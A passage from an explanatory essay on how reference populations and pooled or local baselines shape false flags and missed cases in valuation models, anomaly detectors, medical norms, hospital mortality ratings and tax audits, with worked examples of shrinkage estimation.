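| A | $300,000 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.42 |
| B | $360,000 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| C | $240,000 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| D | $480,000 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.08 |

The trees' estimates are $330,000, $270,000 and $345,000, and their average is $315,000. Multiplying each past sale's price by its weight and adding the results gives the same figure. *Generalized Random Forests* (2016) describes these weights as a measure of how often a past case falls into the same leaf as the new one. The forest is therefore a kind of nearest-neighbour method, with nearness defined by the trees' rules. Those rules come from whatever features helped to predict price, so two houses count as similar if they match on those features, even if they differ in other ways. Sale A became the main comparison through these rules rather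 than by anyone's choice, and the next house will have a different set of comparison sales.

Many valuation models use boosting instead, in which each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier trees. The Cook County Assessor's Office, which values homes in and around Chicago for property tax, explains its boosted model using a house from a public data set. The first tree puts the house in a leaf worth $184,306 and the second adds about $3,322, for an estimate of $187,627. The first leaf includes sales of houses built in 1959 and 2008, and the office says an appraiser would probably laugh at such comparisons. After ten trees, none of the ten sales shown shares every leaf with the house. The office therefore ranks sales by the percentage of leaves they share with the house, and the top two, at 60 per cent, are close to it in size and age.

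The office has since checked about 113,000 comparisons chosen in this way. Jardine (2024), in *Measuring Impact*, reports that the median comparison was 1,501 feet from the house it was meant to explain, and that the comparisons had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's estimates. This is good evidence that the lists reflect what the model does, but it doesn't show whether the model's estimates are right.

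Shared leaves are a rough guide to influence, but Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, derive the exact weight of each past sale in an estimate from a boosted model trained on squared error. The calculation starts from the average of all sales in the file, so a house on the far side of the county initially counts as much as the one next door. Each tree then shifts the weights. The result is exact only if the trees' rules are treated as fixed. Past sales determined those rules, so a sale with no weight in an estimate may still have helped determine the weights of other sales. Geertsema and Lu also prove that no such exact weights exist for a broad class of neural networks.

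### Most cases are normal, and rare cases are suspicious

A valuation model learns from known prices, but most anomaly detectors learn from past cases that nobody has labeled as honest or dishonest. These detectors rely instead on the assumptions that most cases in the file are normal and that rare cases are suspicious.

Chandola and colleagues warn that a detector will raise many false alarms if normal cases are not far more frequent than anomalies. Real data often don't fully meet this condition. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, note that real data sets tend to contain undetected or mislabelled anomalies, which researchers call contamination. According to *IMPACT* (2026), a model trained on contaminated data will pass new anomalies that resemble the old ones, so it misses more cases. For example,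 if past tax fraud went uncaught, the detector learns to treat that kind of fraud as normal.

The usual way to deal with anomalies in the training data is to remove the strangest cases. In *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany (2026) tested a detector on 57 data sets with anomalies left in the training data. When the detector skipped the most unusual 20 per cent of each training batch, its average score rose from 0.19 to 0.34, on a scale where 1 means that every true anomaly ranks above every normal case. They note that the filter implicitly assumes that anomalies make up less than 20 per cent of the data.

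If 19 of 20 cafés in the city where most under-report, discussed again here, hide a quarter of their sales, stock that costs 30 per cent of their true sales appears as 40 per cent. The honest café, at 30 per cent, has a z-score of −4.4 against +0.2 for the others, so the filter drops it first. Liu and colleagues use small samples partly because anomalies are harder to detect when there are many of them together, but a random sample of these cafés would still be about 95 per cent dishonest. An auditor who knows that a low ratio is not a sign of under-reporting can clear the honest café, but will still find no reason in the file to suspect the other 19.

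The assumption about rarity fails when an honest group is small. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) clean a training file by deleting cases in sparse regions, which they identify by how an autoencoder reconstructs the cases early in its training. Across eight detectors and ten data sets, the cleaning raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false flags, by 11.2 per cent on average. They acknowledge that rare cases may carry useful information but treat all of them as harmful noise. That is reasonable for a computer network under attack, but in a file of people or firms, the cleaning could delete every member of a small honest trade before training starts. The detector would then have no examples of that trade when it judged the next member. The loss would barely change an average score because the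 group is so small.

Suppose a file holds 10,000 firms, including 50 honest firms in one unusual trade and 50 frauds scattered among the other trades, and both groups stand out equally from the rest. An auditor who has time for 100 cases and asks for the most unusual 1 per cent gets exactly these 100 firms. Half the flags are false, and all the false ones fall on the unusual trade, while none of the other 9,900 honest firms is flagged.

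## What does a mismatched reference do to the people it judges?

The 50 honest firms in the unusual trade received all the false flags because their trade's values were far from those of the rest of the file. In most real files the difference is smaller. A group's values overlap with the reference population's but run a little higher or lower, or vary more. The reference is still mismatched, meaning that its normal values differ from those of the judged person's group. If the values follow the normal distribution, we can calculate how many extra false flags and missed cases a given difference causes.

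### Ten points on a blood test

Suppose a laboratory sets the range for an invented blood test using healthy people from the majority. Their results have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so the central 95 per cent runs from 80.4 to 119.6, or 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. The laboratory will flag one in twenty healthy people from the majority.

Healthy people in a smaller group average 110, with the same standard deviation. The upper limit is only 0.96 standard deviations above their mean, and 16.9 per cent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. The lower limit is almost three standard deviations below their mean and adds another 0.2 per cent. The laboratory therefore flags 17 per cent of the healthy people in this group, more than three times the majority's rate. In general:

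share flagged = Φ((−1.96 − m) / s) + 1 − Φ((1.96 − m) / s)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, m is the distance from the reference mean to the group's mean, and s is the group's standard deviation. Both m and s are measured in the reference population's standard deviations, and both equal 1 in the example.

The last column of the table supposes that an illness lowers every patient's result by 30 points.

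| Healthy values in the group | Healthy members flagged | Sick members caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 100, standard deviation 10 (same as reference) | 5.0% | 85% |
| Mean 105, standard deviation 10 | 7.9% | 71% |
| Mean 110, standard deviation 10 | 17.0% | 52% |
| Mean 120, standard deviation 10 | 51.6% | 17% |
| Mean 100, standard deviation 15 | 19.1% | 76% |

The last row shows that a group can have the same average as the majority and still get almost four times as many false flags, because its healthy members vary more.

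The same shift also causes missed cases. If a patient from the group that averages 110 has a result of 90, it is two standard deviations below the group's mean but only one below the mean the laboratory uses, so the laboratory treats it as normal. The shift makes an illness that raises results easier to detect in this group. If the illness raises them by 30 points, the laboratory catches 98 per cent of the group's sick members, compared with 85 per cent of the majority's.

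Suppose this group makes up a tenth of the population. Among 1,000 healthy people, the laboratory flags 45 of the 900 in the majority and 17 of the 100 in the group, so the group receives 27 per cent of the false flags. Widening the limits reduces false flags but divides them more unequally. With limits three standard deviations from the mean, there would be about 47 false flags among 10,000 healthy people, 24 in the majority and 23 in the group.

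If the laboratory recruited its healthy volunteers from both groups in proportion to their numbers, the central 95 per cent of the values would run from about 80.8 to 121.8. The laboratory would then flag 12 per cent of the smaller group and 4.2 per cent of the majority. A representative sample narrows the gap but leaves most of it, because nine-tenths of the values used to set the limits still come from the majority.

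A range based on equal numbers from each group would flag 5 per cent of each, mostly for low results in one and high results in the other. The rates match only because the two groups vary equally. If the groups had the same mean but one had 1.5 times the spread of the other, a range based on equal numbers would flag 8.9 per cent of the more varied group and 1.1 per cent of the other.

### Norms for the thickness of the brain

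Brain researchers have run into this problem with normative models, which use scans of healthy people to predict how thick the cortex (the brain's outer layer) should be in each region for someone of a given age and sex. A person's deviation score is the difference between their measured and predicted thickness, divided by the typical size of that difference, so it works like a z-score. Researchers often read a strongly negative score as a sign that something is wrong with the brain.

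In 2024 a team used three sets of norms to score brain scans of Asian, Black and White participants from the Human Connectome Project and UK Biobank. An earlier project had trained the first set on about 58,000 scans of people whose race was unrecorded. The team trained the other two, one without race as an input and one with it. It then counted the brain regions where two groups' average deviation scores differed by more than chance would explain.

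| Groups compared | Race unrecorded | New norms without race | New norms with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome Project, White and Black | 55% | 51% | 5% |
| Connectome Project, White and Asian | 40% | 49% | 9% |
| UK Biobank, White and Black | 45% | 37% | 7% |
| UK Biobank, White and Asian | 17% | 25% | 19% |

White participants, who made up most of the data, averaged close to zero under all three sets. Under the first set, Black and Asian participants had negative scores across most of the brain, because the norms predicted a thicker cortex than these participants had. A doctor who took those scores at face value could have mistaken the effect of a mismatched reference for disease.

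Adding race removed most of the differences in three of the four comparisons, but not for Asian participants in UK Biobank. The team suggested that it had too few Asian participants to estimate their norm, or that a simple marker for race was too rigid. Such a marker shifts a group's predicted average but not its predicted spread, and the last row of the blood-test table shows how much a wrong spread matters. Asian participants in UK Biobank did have more extreme scores than the other two groups under every set of norms. Adding race also did not equalise the size of the errors. In the Connectome Project, the residuals of White and Black participants differed in 28 per cent of regions when the norms left out race and in 54 per cent when they included it.

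The team then tried to predict each participant's self-reported race from the deviation scores alone. It measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. In the Connectome Project, the average AUC was 0.86 for the first set of norms, 0.81 for the norms without race and 0.85 for those with it. In UK Biobank, it was 0.83, 0.73 and 0.77. Putting race into the formula therefore did not remove race from the scores, though this doesn't prove that any person received a false flag, since a classifier can combine many differences that are each too small to matter.

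The team warned against treating the differences as biological, since race stands in for many other things, including income, living conditions and racism. The mismatch may also begin before anyone fits a norm, because the software that measures the scans first aligns them to a template brain averaged from 129 White people, 15 Asian people and one person of mixed race.

More recent evidence suggests that a wide enough pool can make the race input unnecessary. In *Empirical validation of race-neutral normative brain morphometry models across ethnoracially diverse populations*, Ge, Yu and colleagues (2026) took norms built without race, using 37,407 healthy people in 87 data sets, and tested them on 4,862 other healthy people from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas. In every group, average prediction errors were below 5 per cent of the measured value for cortical thickness and below 10 per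 cent for area and volume.

Average error is an insensitive test for a mismatch, though. If a group's mean lay half a standard deviation from the prediction, its average error would grow by only about 12 per cent, while its rate of false flags would rise from 5 to 7.9 per cent. Average z-scores are a more direct test, and Ge and colleagues found them close to zero for every group in the three measures they give as examples. However, they adjusted the new scans before scoring them, to remove differences between scanning sites. Where one site scanned mainly one group, that adjustment could also remove part of the group's real difference.

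Ge and colleagues' norms predicted brain measurements for 123 people of Chinese ancestry about as well as norms built from 43,037 Chinese people. *Population-specific brain charts reveal Chinese-Western differences in neurodevelopmental trajectories* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues for separate charts. Ge and colleagues think their norms may do well on Chinese scans because their training data included Asian participants, whereas earlier comparisons used mostly Western norms that left Asian people out. They acknowledge that their sample still skews towards White people. They also chose not to test whether their scores could predict race, which they thought would imply that race is biological. Their norms therefore can't be compared with the 2024 norms on that test.

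### Changing who counts as healthy

Comparing finished norms can't isolate the effect of the training group, because the norms also differ in method and size. In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) varied only the training group. They trained anomaly detectors only on images labelled normal, drawn from three public collections of chest X-rays. They changed the share of women in the training images from 0 to 100 per cent while keeping the total number of images constant, and did the same for age and, in one collection, for race. They repeated each run ten times and trained 1,560 models in all.

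The test images were half healthy and half diseased, with equal numbers from each group. The measure for each group is the chance that a diseased image from any group gets a higher anomaly score than a healthy image from that group. It was chosen because the usual AUC, calculated separately within each group, can hide a mismatch. If a detector adds ten points to every woman's score, sick or healthy, it still ranks sick women above healthy ones just as well. But a hospital that uses one cut-off for everybody will flag many more healthy women.

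Performance for a group rose in a nearly straight line with its share of the training images. The correlation was 0.98 for sex and 0.97 for age, but only 0.68 for race. Meissen and colleagues could predict the results for mixtures from the results at 0 and 100 per cent alone, to within about 0.006 on average. Going from no women to only women in the training images raised performance for women by about 0.09, and going from no men to only men raised performance for men by about 0.05. A second type of detector showed the same pattern.

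Training on half men and half women did not equalise the results. Men did better in all three collections, and in one the figure was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. The results for the two sexes were closest when women made up 70 per cent of the training data in one collection, 80 per cent in another and 100 per cent in the third. Results were worse for patients over 60 than for those under 32 in one collection (0.63 against 0.73) but better in the other two. Balanced training did equalise the results for Black and White patients with the main detector.

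Meissen and colleagues suspect that some groups are harder for the detectors to learn, much as the half-and-half range in the blood-test example flags more people from the group that varies more. Errors in the labels are another possible cause. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports and makes more mistakes with the oldest patients. If the software labels a sick old patient as healthy, a detector's correct flag counts as a false one.

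The disadvantages of age and sex also added up. In an experiment that used one Boston hospital's own mix of patients, the gap between men and women was 0.042 among the young and 0.085 among the old. A hospital that checked sex and age separately would underestimate how poorly the detector worked for old women.

### Old brains and old scanners

Newer detectors have the same problem. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six of them on nearly 3,000 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89 and tested them on 725 scans of other healthy people. With all six, the share of healthy tissue flagged as abnormal rose with age and was higher in men than in women. All 725 scans came from one scanner, so differences between machines can't explain this. Part of the reason may be that more than half of the training scans came from two projects,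 one on young adults and one on development. The changes that normal ageing causes in the brain may also contribute.

Age had much less effect on how well the detectors outlined tumours. Only one of the six did this worse in older patients, so the harm to them was mainly false flags. The most accurate detectors were also among the least biased, which suggests that a hospital would not have to give up accuracy to treat patients equally here.

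Training on more healthy scans hardly helped. When Frotscher and colleagues cut the training set to 3 per cent of its size, or 92 people, most of the detectors did about as well as before. A larger sample is not enough for a simple range either. It makes the limits more precise, but they settle around the same values as long as the groups' shares stay the same.

A reference population reflects the scanners used as well as the people scanned. The detectors raised the most false alarms on healthy scans from weaker 1.5-tesla scanners, which were rare in the training data and also gave poorer images. A healthy patient may therefore be wrongly flagged because their clinic can't afford a newer scanner. Equipment leaves such strong traces in chest X-rays that a standard network could tell almost perfectly which collection an image came from, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography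 Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The same paper reports that classifiers trained on labelled diseases did worse for patients under 40 and over 65, the age groups with fewer images.

### Cheats who hide in a small group

A small group can also hide its own wrongdoers. The earlier file of small firms had five honest petrol stations, with cost ratios of 86 to 90. If one dishonest station reported 97, its local outlier factor (LOF) would be 3.4 with three neighbours. If three dishonest stations reported 97, 98 and 99, each would have the other two among its three neighbours and would score only 1.8, an effect statisticians call masking.

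The problem gets worse when there are fewer honest stations. If the only honest stations were those at 86, 88 and 90, they would be as isolated as the three cheats. Each cheat would then score just under 1, where 1 is the score of an ordinary case.

*Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) reports an experiment that deleted members of one group at random, honest and suspicious alike, from data in which the suspicious cases sat close together. As the group shrank, LOF flagged a smaller share of its members and made more false flags in the other group. An isolation forest flagged the shrinking group more often, with more false flags. So did an autoencoder, because its training reduces total error, and a few cases add little to that total. Having little data on a group can therefore cause a detector to miss its cheats or wrongly flag its honest members, depending on which detector the auditor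 uses.

### Who pays for each error

The people judged bear most of the burden of false flags. A patient may go through further tests, unnecessary treatment and months of worry, and an honest shopkeeper has to find receipts and perhaps pay an accountant. The institution pays staff to follow up the flags, but it sees only a small increase in the total number. In the blood-test example, the laboratory flags 6.2 per cent of all healthy people instead of 5. Unless somebody counts the flags by group, the laboratory has little reason to suspect that one group's rate is 17 per cent.

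Who is harmed by a missed case depends on what the institution is looking for. A tax office that misses hidden sales loses the tax, and other taxpayers make up the difference. An insurer whose norm makes a risky group look safe has to pay that group's claims. Both have a financial reason to find their mistakes. In medicine the patient is harmed, and the hospital may never learn of it because nobody follows up a result that looked normal.

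Sometimes the institution gains from the mismatch. The US National Football League agreed to compensate retired players for brain injuries, and the assessments could compare Black players' test scores with lower norms than White players' scores. When they did, a Black player needed a more serious impairment to qualify for payments that could run to six or seven figures. The League announced in June 2021 that it intended to end the practice, and the parties agreed on a new framework that October. The harm came from using the average of the player's own group as the standard for a healthy brain.

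When an institution can check only a fixed number of cases, over-policing a minority also means under-policing the majority, as *FairOD* (2020) points out. The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Suppose two trades cheat equally often, but a mismatched norm leads a tax office to audit 17 per cent of the firms in one and 5 per cent in the other. Its files will then show more than three times as many known cheats per thousand firms in the first trade, and a model trained on those files will rate that trade as more dishonest.

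## When should a baseline be local, and when pooled?

Judging each group by its own members can fix a mismatched reference, but the resulting baseline is unstable when the group is small. A tax office that flags too many firms in an unusual trade could compute a separate norm for that trade, but if the trade has only five firms, one firm's bad year can move the norm by several points. A pooled baseline barely changes from year to year, though it may be wrong for that trade every time. The better choice is the baseline with the smaller error, which a little algebra can identify.

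### Chance error against mismatch

Suppose the tax office wants to know the normal cost of sales in each trade, as a percentage of turnover. Let θ be a trade's true average, which the office could learn only from unlimited data, and let σ be the standard deviation among firms in the trade. The average of n firms misses θ by chance, and the square of its error is σ²/n on average. The pooled average, μ, misses θ by the trade's distance from the pool, δ = θ − μ. (We can ignore the chance error in μ, because the pool is large.) The local average is therefore the better estimate when

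σ²/n < δ², or n > σ²/δ²

If σ is 10 points, the number of firms needed falls quickly as the trade becomes more unusual.

| Trade's true distance from the pool | Squared error of the pooled average | Local average is better with more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 100 firms |
| 2 points | 4 | 25 firms |
| 5 points | 25 | 4 firms |
| 10 points | 100 | 1 firm |

No fixed minimum size suits all these trades. With this spread, a minimum of 50 firms, like the one the ATO sets for some of its benchmarks, is right for a trade about 1.4 points from the pool. A trade ten points away would do better with its own average once it has two firms, but under this rule it would stay on the pooled norm until it has 50.

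Estimating a range takes more data than estimating an average. An upper limit set at the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations has chance error from both figures, so its error variance is about 2.9 times that of the mean alone, σ²/n. A trade two points from the pool, with the same spread, therefore needs about 73 firms instead of 25.

The office can't apply the rule directly, because it would have to know δ, and therefore the trade's true average. But it can find out how far trades' averages typically are from the pooled average, which is enough to combine the two baselines.

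### Combining the two averages

A two-level model describes both sources of error. At the upper level, the true averages of the trades follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. At the lower level, the firms in each trade scatter around their trade's average with standard deviation σ. The office gives a weight w to the trade's own average and the rest to the pooled one:

estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × μ

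The own average contributes a chance error and the pooled average contributes the trade's distance from the pool. These errors are independent, so the squared error, averaged over all trades, is

w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × τ²

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which happens when wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ². Solving for w gives

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) = n / (n + k), where k = σ²/τ²

Statisticians call this pull towards the pooled average "shrinkage" or "partial pooling", and insurers call w the "credibility" of a customer's own record. If both levels of the model are right, no other estimate from the same data has a lower average squared error.

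Suppose σ is 10 and τ is 4, and that five fishmongers average 70 per cent while the pooled average is 60. Then k is 100/16, or 6.25, so the pooled average counts for as much as 6.25 fishmongers. The local average gets a weight of 5/(5 + 6.25), or 0.44, and the estimate is 60 + 0.44 × 10 = 64.4. The table shows the estimate for other numbers of fishmongers with the same average.

| Fishmongers | Weight on their own average | Estimate | Squared error, own average | Squared error, shrunk |
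|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 61.4 | 100 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 64.4 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 68.0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 69.4 | 1 | 0.9 |

The pooled average alone has a squared error of 16 in every row, so the shrunk estimate beats both alternatives on average.

The office also has to estimate τ. Measured averages vary more than true ones because chance adds σ²/n to their variance. If the averages of many five-firm trades have a variance of 36, chance accounts for 20 of it and τ² is the remaining 16. This estimate is imprecise when there are few groups. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) applied the method to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The standard error of the τ² estimate was about a third of the estimate itself.

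The same data show how much shrinkage depends on sample size. One city had 29 per cent more infections than the ages of its residents implied, the highest figure of all, but the estimate was very noisy. Shrinkage reduced it to 3.5 per cent, and the city fell to twelfth place. The second city's figure was much more precise and only fell from 21 per cent to 19.

### Eighteen baseball players

The two-level model assumes that the groups come from a common distribution. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved a result that doesn't need this assumption. It applies to anyone estimating three or more means, each with the same known error variance. Shrinking all of them towards a fixed target gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true means are. For m means with an error variance of 1, the formula is

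estimate = target + (1 − (m − 2)/S) × (own mean − target)

Here S is the sum of the squared gaps between the means and the target. The fraction (m − 2)/S takes the place of 1 − w, so the data determine the amount of shrinkage. If the target is a bad guess, S is large and the means hardly move toward it.

Efron and Morris tried a version of this rule on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of his turns at bat that ended in a hit) over his first 45 turns in the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. The rule shrank each figure 79 per cent of the way to the average of all 18. On a scale that equalised the players' error variances, this reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01.

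Shrinkage reduced the total error but made three of the 18 predictions worse. One was for Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He batted .400 in his first 45 turns and .346 afterwards, while the shrunk estimate was .290. The theorem allows a much larger increase in error for a single player. With 18 means, the expected squared error for one of them can be 4.6 times what it would be without shrinkage.

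Efron and Morris therefore tested a cap on how far the rule could move a player's estimate from his own record. One version cut the worst case from 4.6 times to about 1.5 and kept 80 per cent of the theoretical savings. It estimated Clemente's average at .351, which was almost exactly right. But it made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then batted .316, because his slow start was bad luck and the cap kept his estimate closer to it.

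### Which groups lose

We can work out in advance how far a group must lie from the pool to lose by shrinkage. For a trade at a fixed distance δ, the expected squared error of the shrunk estimate is w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²δ². This is worse than the trade's own average when it exceeds σ²/n, which rearranges to

δ² > (σ²/n) × (1 + w)/(1 − w)

Substituting the formula for w turns the right-hand side into 2τ² + σ²/n. Partial pooling is therefore less accurate than the local average for a group whose true average is more than √(2τ² + σ²/n) from the pooled one. For trades with five firms, that distance is √(32 + 20), or 7.2 points. If the normal model is right, about 7 per cent of trades are that far from the pooled average.

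| Trade's true distance from the pool | Squared error, own average | Squared error, shrunk | Squared error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 points | 20 | 9 | 16 |
| 7.2 points | 20 | 20 | 52 |
| 12 points | 20 | 48 | 144 |

Suppose the office flags any firm more than 19.6 points from its trade's norm. In a trade whose true norm is 12 points above the pooled norm, it would flag 22 per cent of honest firms using the pooled norm, 11 per cent using the shrunk norm and 7 per cent using the average of five firms from the trade. Shrinkage flags half as many of these honest firms as pooling does, but the other trades' gain still comes partly from harm to this trade's firms.

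You can't tell from five firms whether pooling makes the estimate for their trade worse, because a measured average of 72 may come from an unusual trade or from luck. Outside knowledge can help, as Clemente's earlier seasons would have. More data also reduces the damage. For a trade 12 points from the overall average, pooling raises the squared error from 20 to 48 with five firms, but only from 4 to 8 with 25.

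Chance errors tend to cancel over the years, but the loss from shrinkage doesn't, because shrinkage always pulls a group in the same direction. A similar pull towards the average can raise the assessments of cheap houses, so their owners pay too much tax.

### Small hospitals and the national average

The pull does more damage when a whole class of groups lies on the same side of the target. The best-documented dispute over this concerns American hospitals. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. According to its *Outcome and Payment Measures*, CMS has published hospitals' 30-day death rates for heart attack patients since June 2007.

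A hospital's raw death rate depends on how sick its patients were, so the CMS model predicted each patient's risk from age and medical history. It then added an effect for the hospital, which it shrank towards a single national average. To get the published rate, CMS divided the number of deaths predicted with the hospital's own effect by the number expected for the same patients at a typical hospital, then multiplied the result by the national rate.

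Many hospitals treat few heart attacks, so this shrinkage was strong. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) studied 208,157 Medicare heart attack patients in 3,629 hospitals and found that the model underestimated death rates at small hospitals. Adding the number of heart attacks each hospital treated significantly improved the predictions.

In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková, Silber and colleagues (2015) fitted the model to two years of records and tested it on patients from the next six months. In those six months, 1,302 patients went to the fifth of hospitals that treated the fewest heart attacks, at most 23 Medicare cases each in three years. The researchers matched each of these patients with five similar patients at the busiest fifth of hospitals. They matched on age, dementia, earlier heart attacks and many other conditions, because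 patients at the small hospitals were on average more than six years older.

| | Small hospitals | Similar patients at large hospitals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who died within 30 days | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 points |
| Prediction, national target | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 points |
| Prediction, target set by patient volume | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 points |

No single small hospital had enough patients to show that the national target was wrong for such hospitals, but together they did. With 1,302 patients, the gap between 23.1 and 28.3 per cent is about four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. The James–Stein theorem doesn't justify the national target either, because it concerns total error under special conditions. George and colleagues describe an "illusion of safe shrinkage" among people who think that shrinking can do no harm.

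### The statisticians' reply

CMS officials were not immediately available to comment on the George study, according to Health Data Management's *Study contends Hospital Compare errs on mortality rates at some facilities*. The closest thing to an official reply is an earlier review that CMS commissioned from a committee of six statisticians after similar complaints, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012). The committee defended shrinkage itself. A hospital with two heart attack patients can only have a raw death rate of 0, 50 or 100 per cent, while its true rate almost certainly lies between 5 and 25 per cent. The committee preferred shrinking such hospitals' rates to omitting the hospitals or publishing the noisy figures.

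The committee was more cautious about which average to pull estimates towards. Some small hospitals are good, and pulling their estimates towards a poor average for small hospitals would be unfair. Quality can also affect patient numbers, since patients may avoid a hospital with a bad record. And small hospitals may have more deaths because their patients are sicker in ways the billing records don't show.

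George and colleagues partly answer these objections. Their fullest model also used nurse and trainee-doctor staffing and whether a hospital could open blocked arteries. These details help tell good small hospitals from bad ones. Deaths were also strongly related to a hospital's number of beds, which its recent heart attack results can hardly have changed. The researchers concede that unrecorded sickness could still explain some of the gap.

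How much that concession matters depends on how the number is used. The committee distinguished between judging a hospital's performance against the national norm and advising a patient where to go. If the extra deaths came from sicker patients, publishing a high rate would unfairly blame small hospitals. But 23.1 per cent was too low as a forecast of how many of their patients would die, whatever the cause. The committee thought it unfortunate that the website was called Hospital Compare when CMS warned against using its figures to compare hospitals.

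The committee also showed that the target and the standard are separate choices. CMS could shrink a small rural hospital's estimated death rate towards the average for small rural hospitals, then compare the result with the national norm. The committee gave top priority to evaluating targets based on hospital characteristics, preferring fixed ones such as bed numbers. It took no position on using patient volume and asked for more study.

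No single volume-based target would suit every illness. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) linked higher volume to fewer deaths from heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients*, a pooled analysis from 2026, found about 10 per cent lower odds of death in high-volume hospitals, though its 17 studies varied widely. *The volume–outcome relationship for hip fractures* found no clear link. Ten of the 20 studies it reviewed showed no association, and two found more deaths in busier hospitals.

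CMS can reduce shrinkage without changing the target by including more cases from each hospital. For payments in fiscal year 2027, its stroke measure covers two years of patients instead of three but adds people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare (Quality Reporting Center, 2026). In a model that shrinks small hospitals' estimates, the shorter period moves those estimates closer to the target, while the extra patients move them away from it.

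### Predicting the target

Basing the target on hospital size is one case of a general method that uses a formula to predict each group's average from facts about the group. For the fishmongers, the target could be the average for food trades. Suppose that average is 66 per cent and the trades' true averages vary by only 2.5 points. Then k rises to 100/6.25, or 16, and the weight on the five fishmongers falls from 0.44 to 0.24. Their estimate becomes 66 + 0.24 × 4, or about 67, up from 64.4.

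The better target therefore comes with a stronger pull. A trade now loses if it is more than 5.7 points from the food average, whereas before it lost if it was more than 7.2 points from the old target. A trade that the office has wrongly classed as food could be worse off than under the old target. Choosing the facts that set the target is the reference class problem again, but the office can now test its choice as George and colleagues did, by adding up predictions for many small groups and comparing the totals with what happened.

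### Groups far outside the usual range

Some groups are unlike any pool they could be shrunk toward. The five ordinary petrol stations in the earlier file of small firms had an average cost ratio of 88 per cent. With a pooled average of 60 and the same σ and τ as before, shrinkage would give an estimate of 72.4. Under the normal model, a true average 28 points from the pool is practically impossible, so most of the gap counts as chance.

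A heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are more common, corrects this. If the true averages follow a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation of 4, the petrol stations' estimate is 83.9. The estimate for the fishmongers, measured at 70, hardly changes, from 64.4 to 64.0. The committee recommended that CMS evaluate such distributions for hospitals.

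The change doesn't help moderately unusual groups. A trade measured at 72 gets an estimate of 65.3 under either distribution, even though shrinkage makes the estimate worse for a trade that is truly 12 points from the pool average. A 12-point gap is small enough that luck remains a plausible explanation under both.

### Shrinking the spread

So far we have assumed that every group has the same spread, which can be as damaging as using a wrong average. George and colleagues found that the hospital effects themselves varied more among small hospitals. In one of their models, the variance for a hospital with 1,000 heart attacks in three years was about a third of that for the smallest hospitals. A larger τ² means a smaller k, so a small hospital's own record should count for more than it would under a single national τ².

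The spread within a group matters too. If the office sets the petrol stations' average correctly at 88 but uses the pooled standard deviation of 10, the suspicious station at 94 has a z-score of +0.6 and passes. Its z-score was +4.2 when measured with the ordinary stations' own standard deviation of 1.4.

Using each group's own spread creates a different problem. If a trade's true standard deviation is 10, the figure computed from five firms will fall anywhere between about 3.5 and 16.7 in 19 samples out of 20. Statisticians therefore shrink the variance as well:

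variance = (d × pooled variance + (n − 1) × own variance) / (d + n − 1)

The number d does for the variance roughly what k does for the average. The more the groups' spreads really differ, the smaller d is. Suppose d = 8, and a trade has five firms with a standard deviation of 15, while the pooled standard deviation is 10. The estimated variance is (8 × 100 + 4 × 225)/12, or about 142, which gives a standard deviation of 11.9. If the trade's true standard deviation is 15 and its average is right, an office that intends to flag 5 per cent of honest firms will flag 12 per cent. With the pooled standard deviation, it would flag 19 per cent.

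## How do tax authorities decide which returns look abnormal?

A tax office can build its reference population, whether pooled or local, from audited returns or from all filed returns. With audited returns, it knows which ones were wrong, but audits are expensive, so it has few to learn from. Using all filed returns gives it millions of examples, but the norm then describes what people declare, which may not be what they owe. The United States uses both. Australia and Italy have built norms for small firms from filed returns and shown them to the firms.

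| System | Reference population | What makes a return stand out |
|---|---|---|
| US: DIF score for individuals | Returns that research auditors checked | It resembles returns that turned out to be wrong |
| US: line-by-line model for individuals | Nearly all individual returns for the year | An entry is far from the model's prediction |
| US: Line Anomaly Recommender for companies | Company returns in the same activity code | An entry is far from the model's prediction |
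| Australia: small business benchmarks | Firms in the same trade and turnover band | A cost ratio falls outside the published range |
| Italy: Sector Studies | Past declarations from the same sector | Declared revenue falls below a predicted figure |

### Returns that auditors have checked

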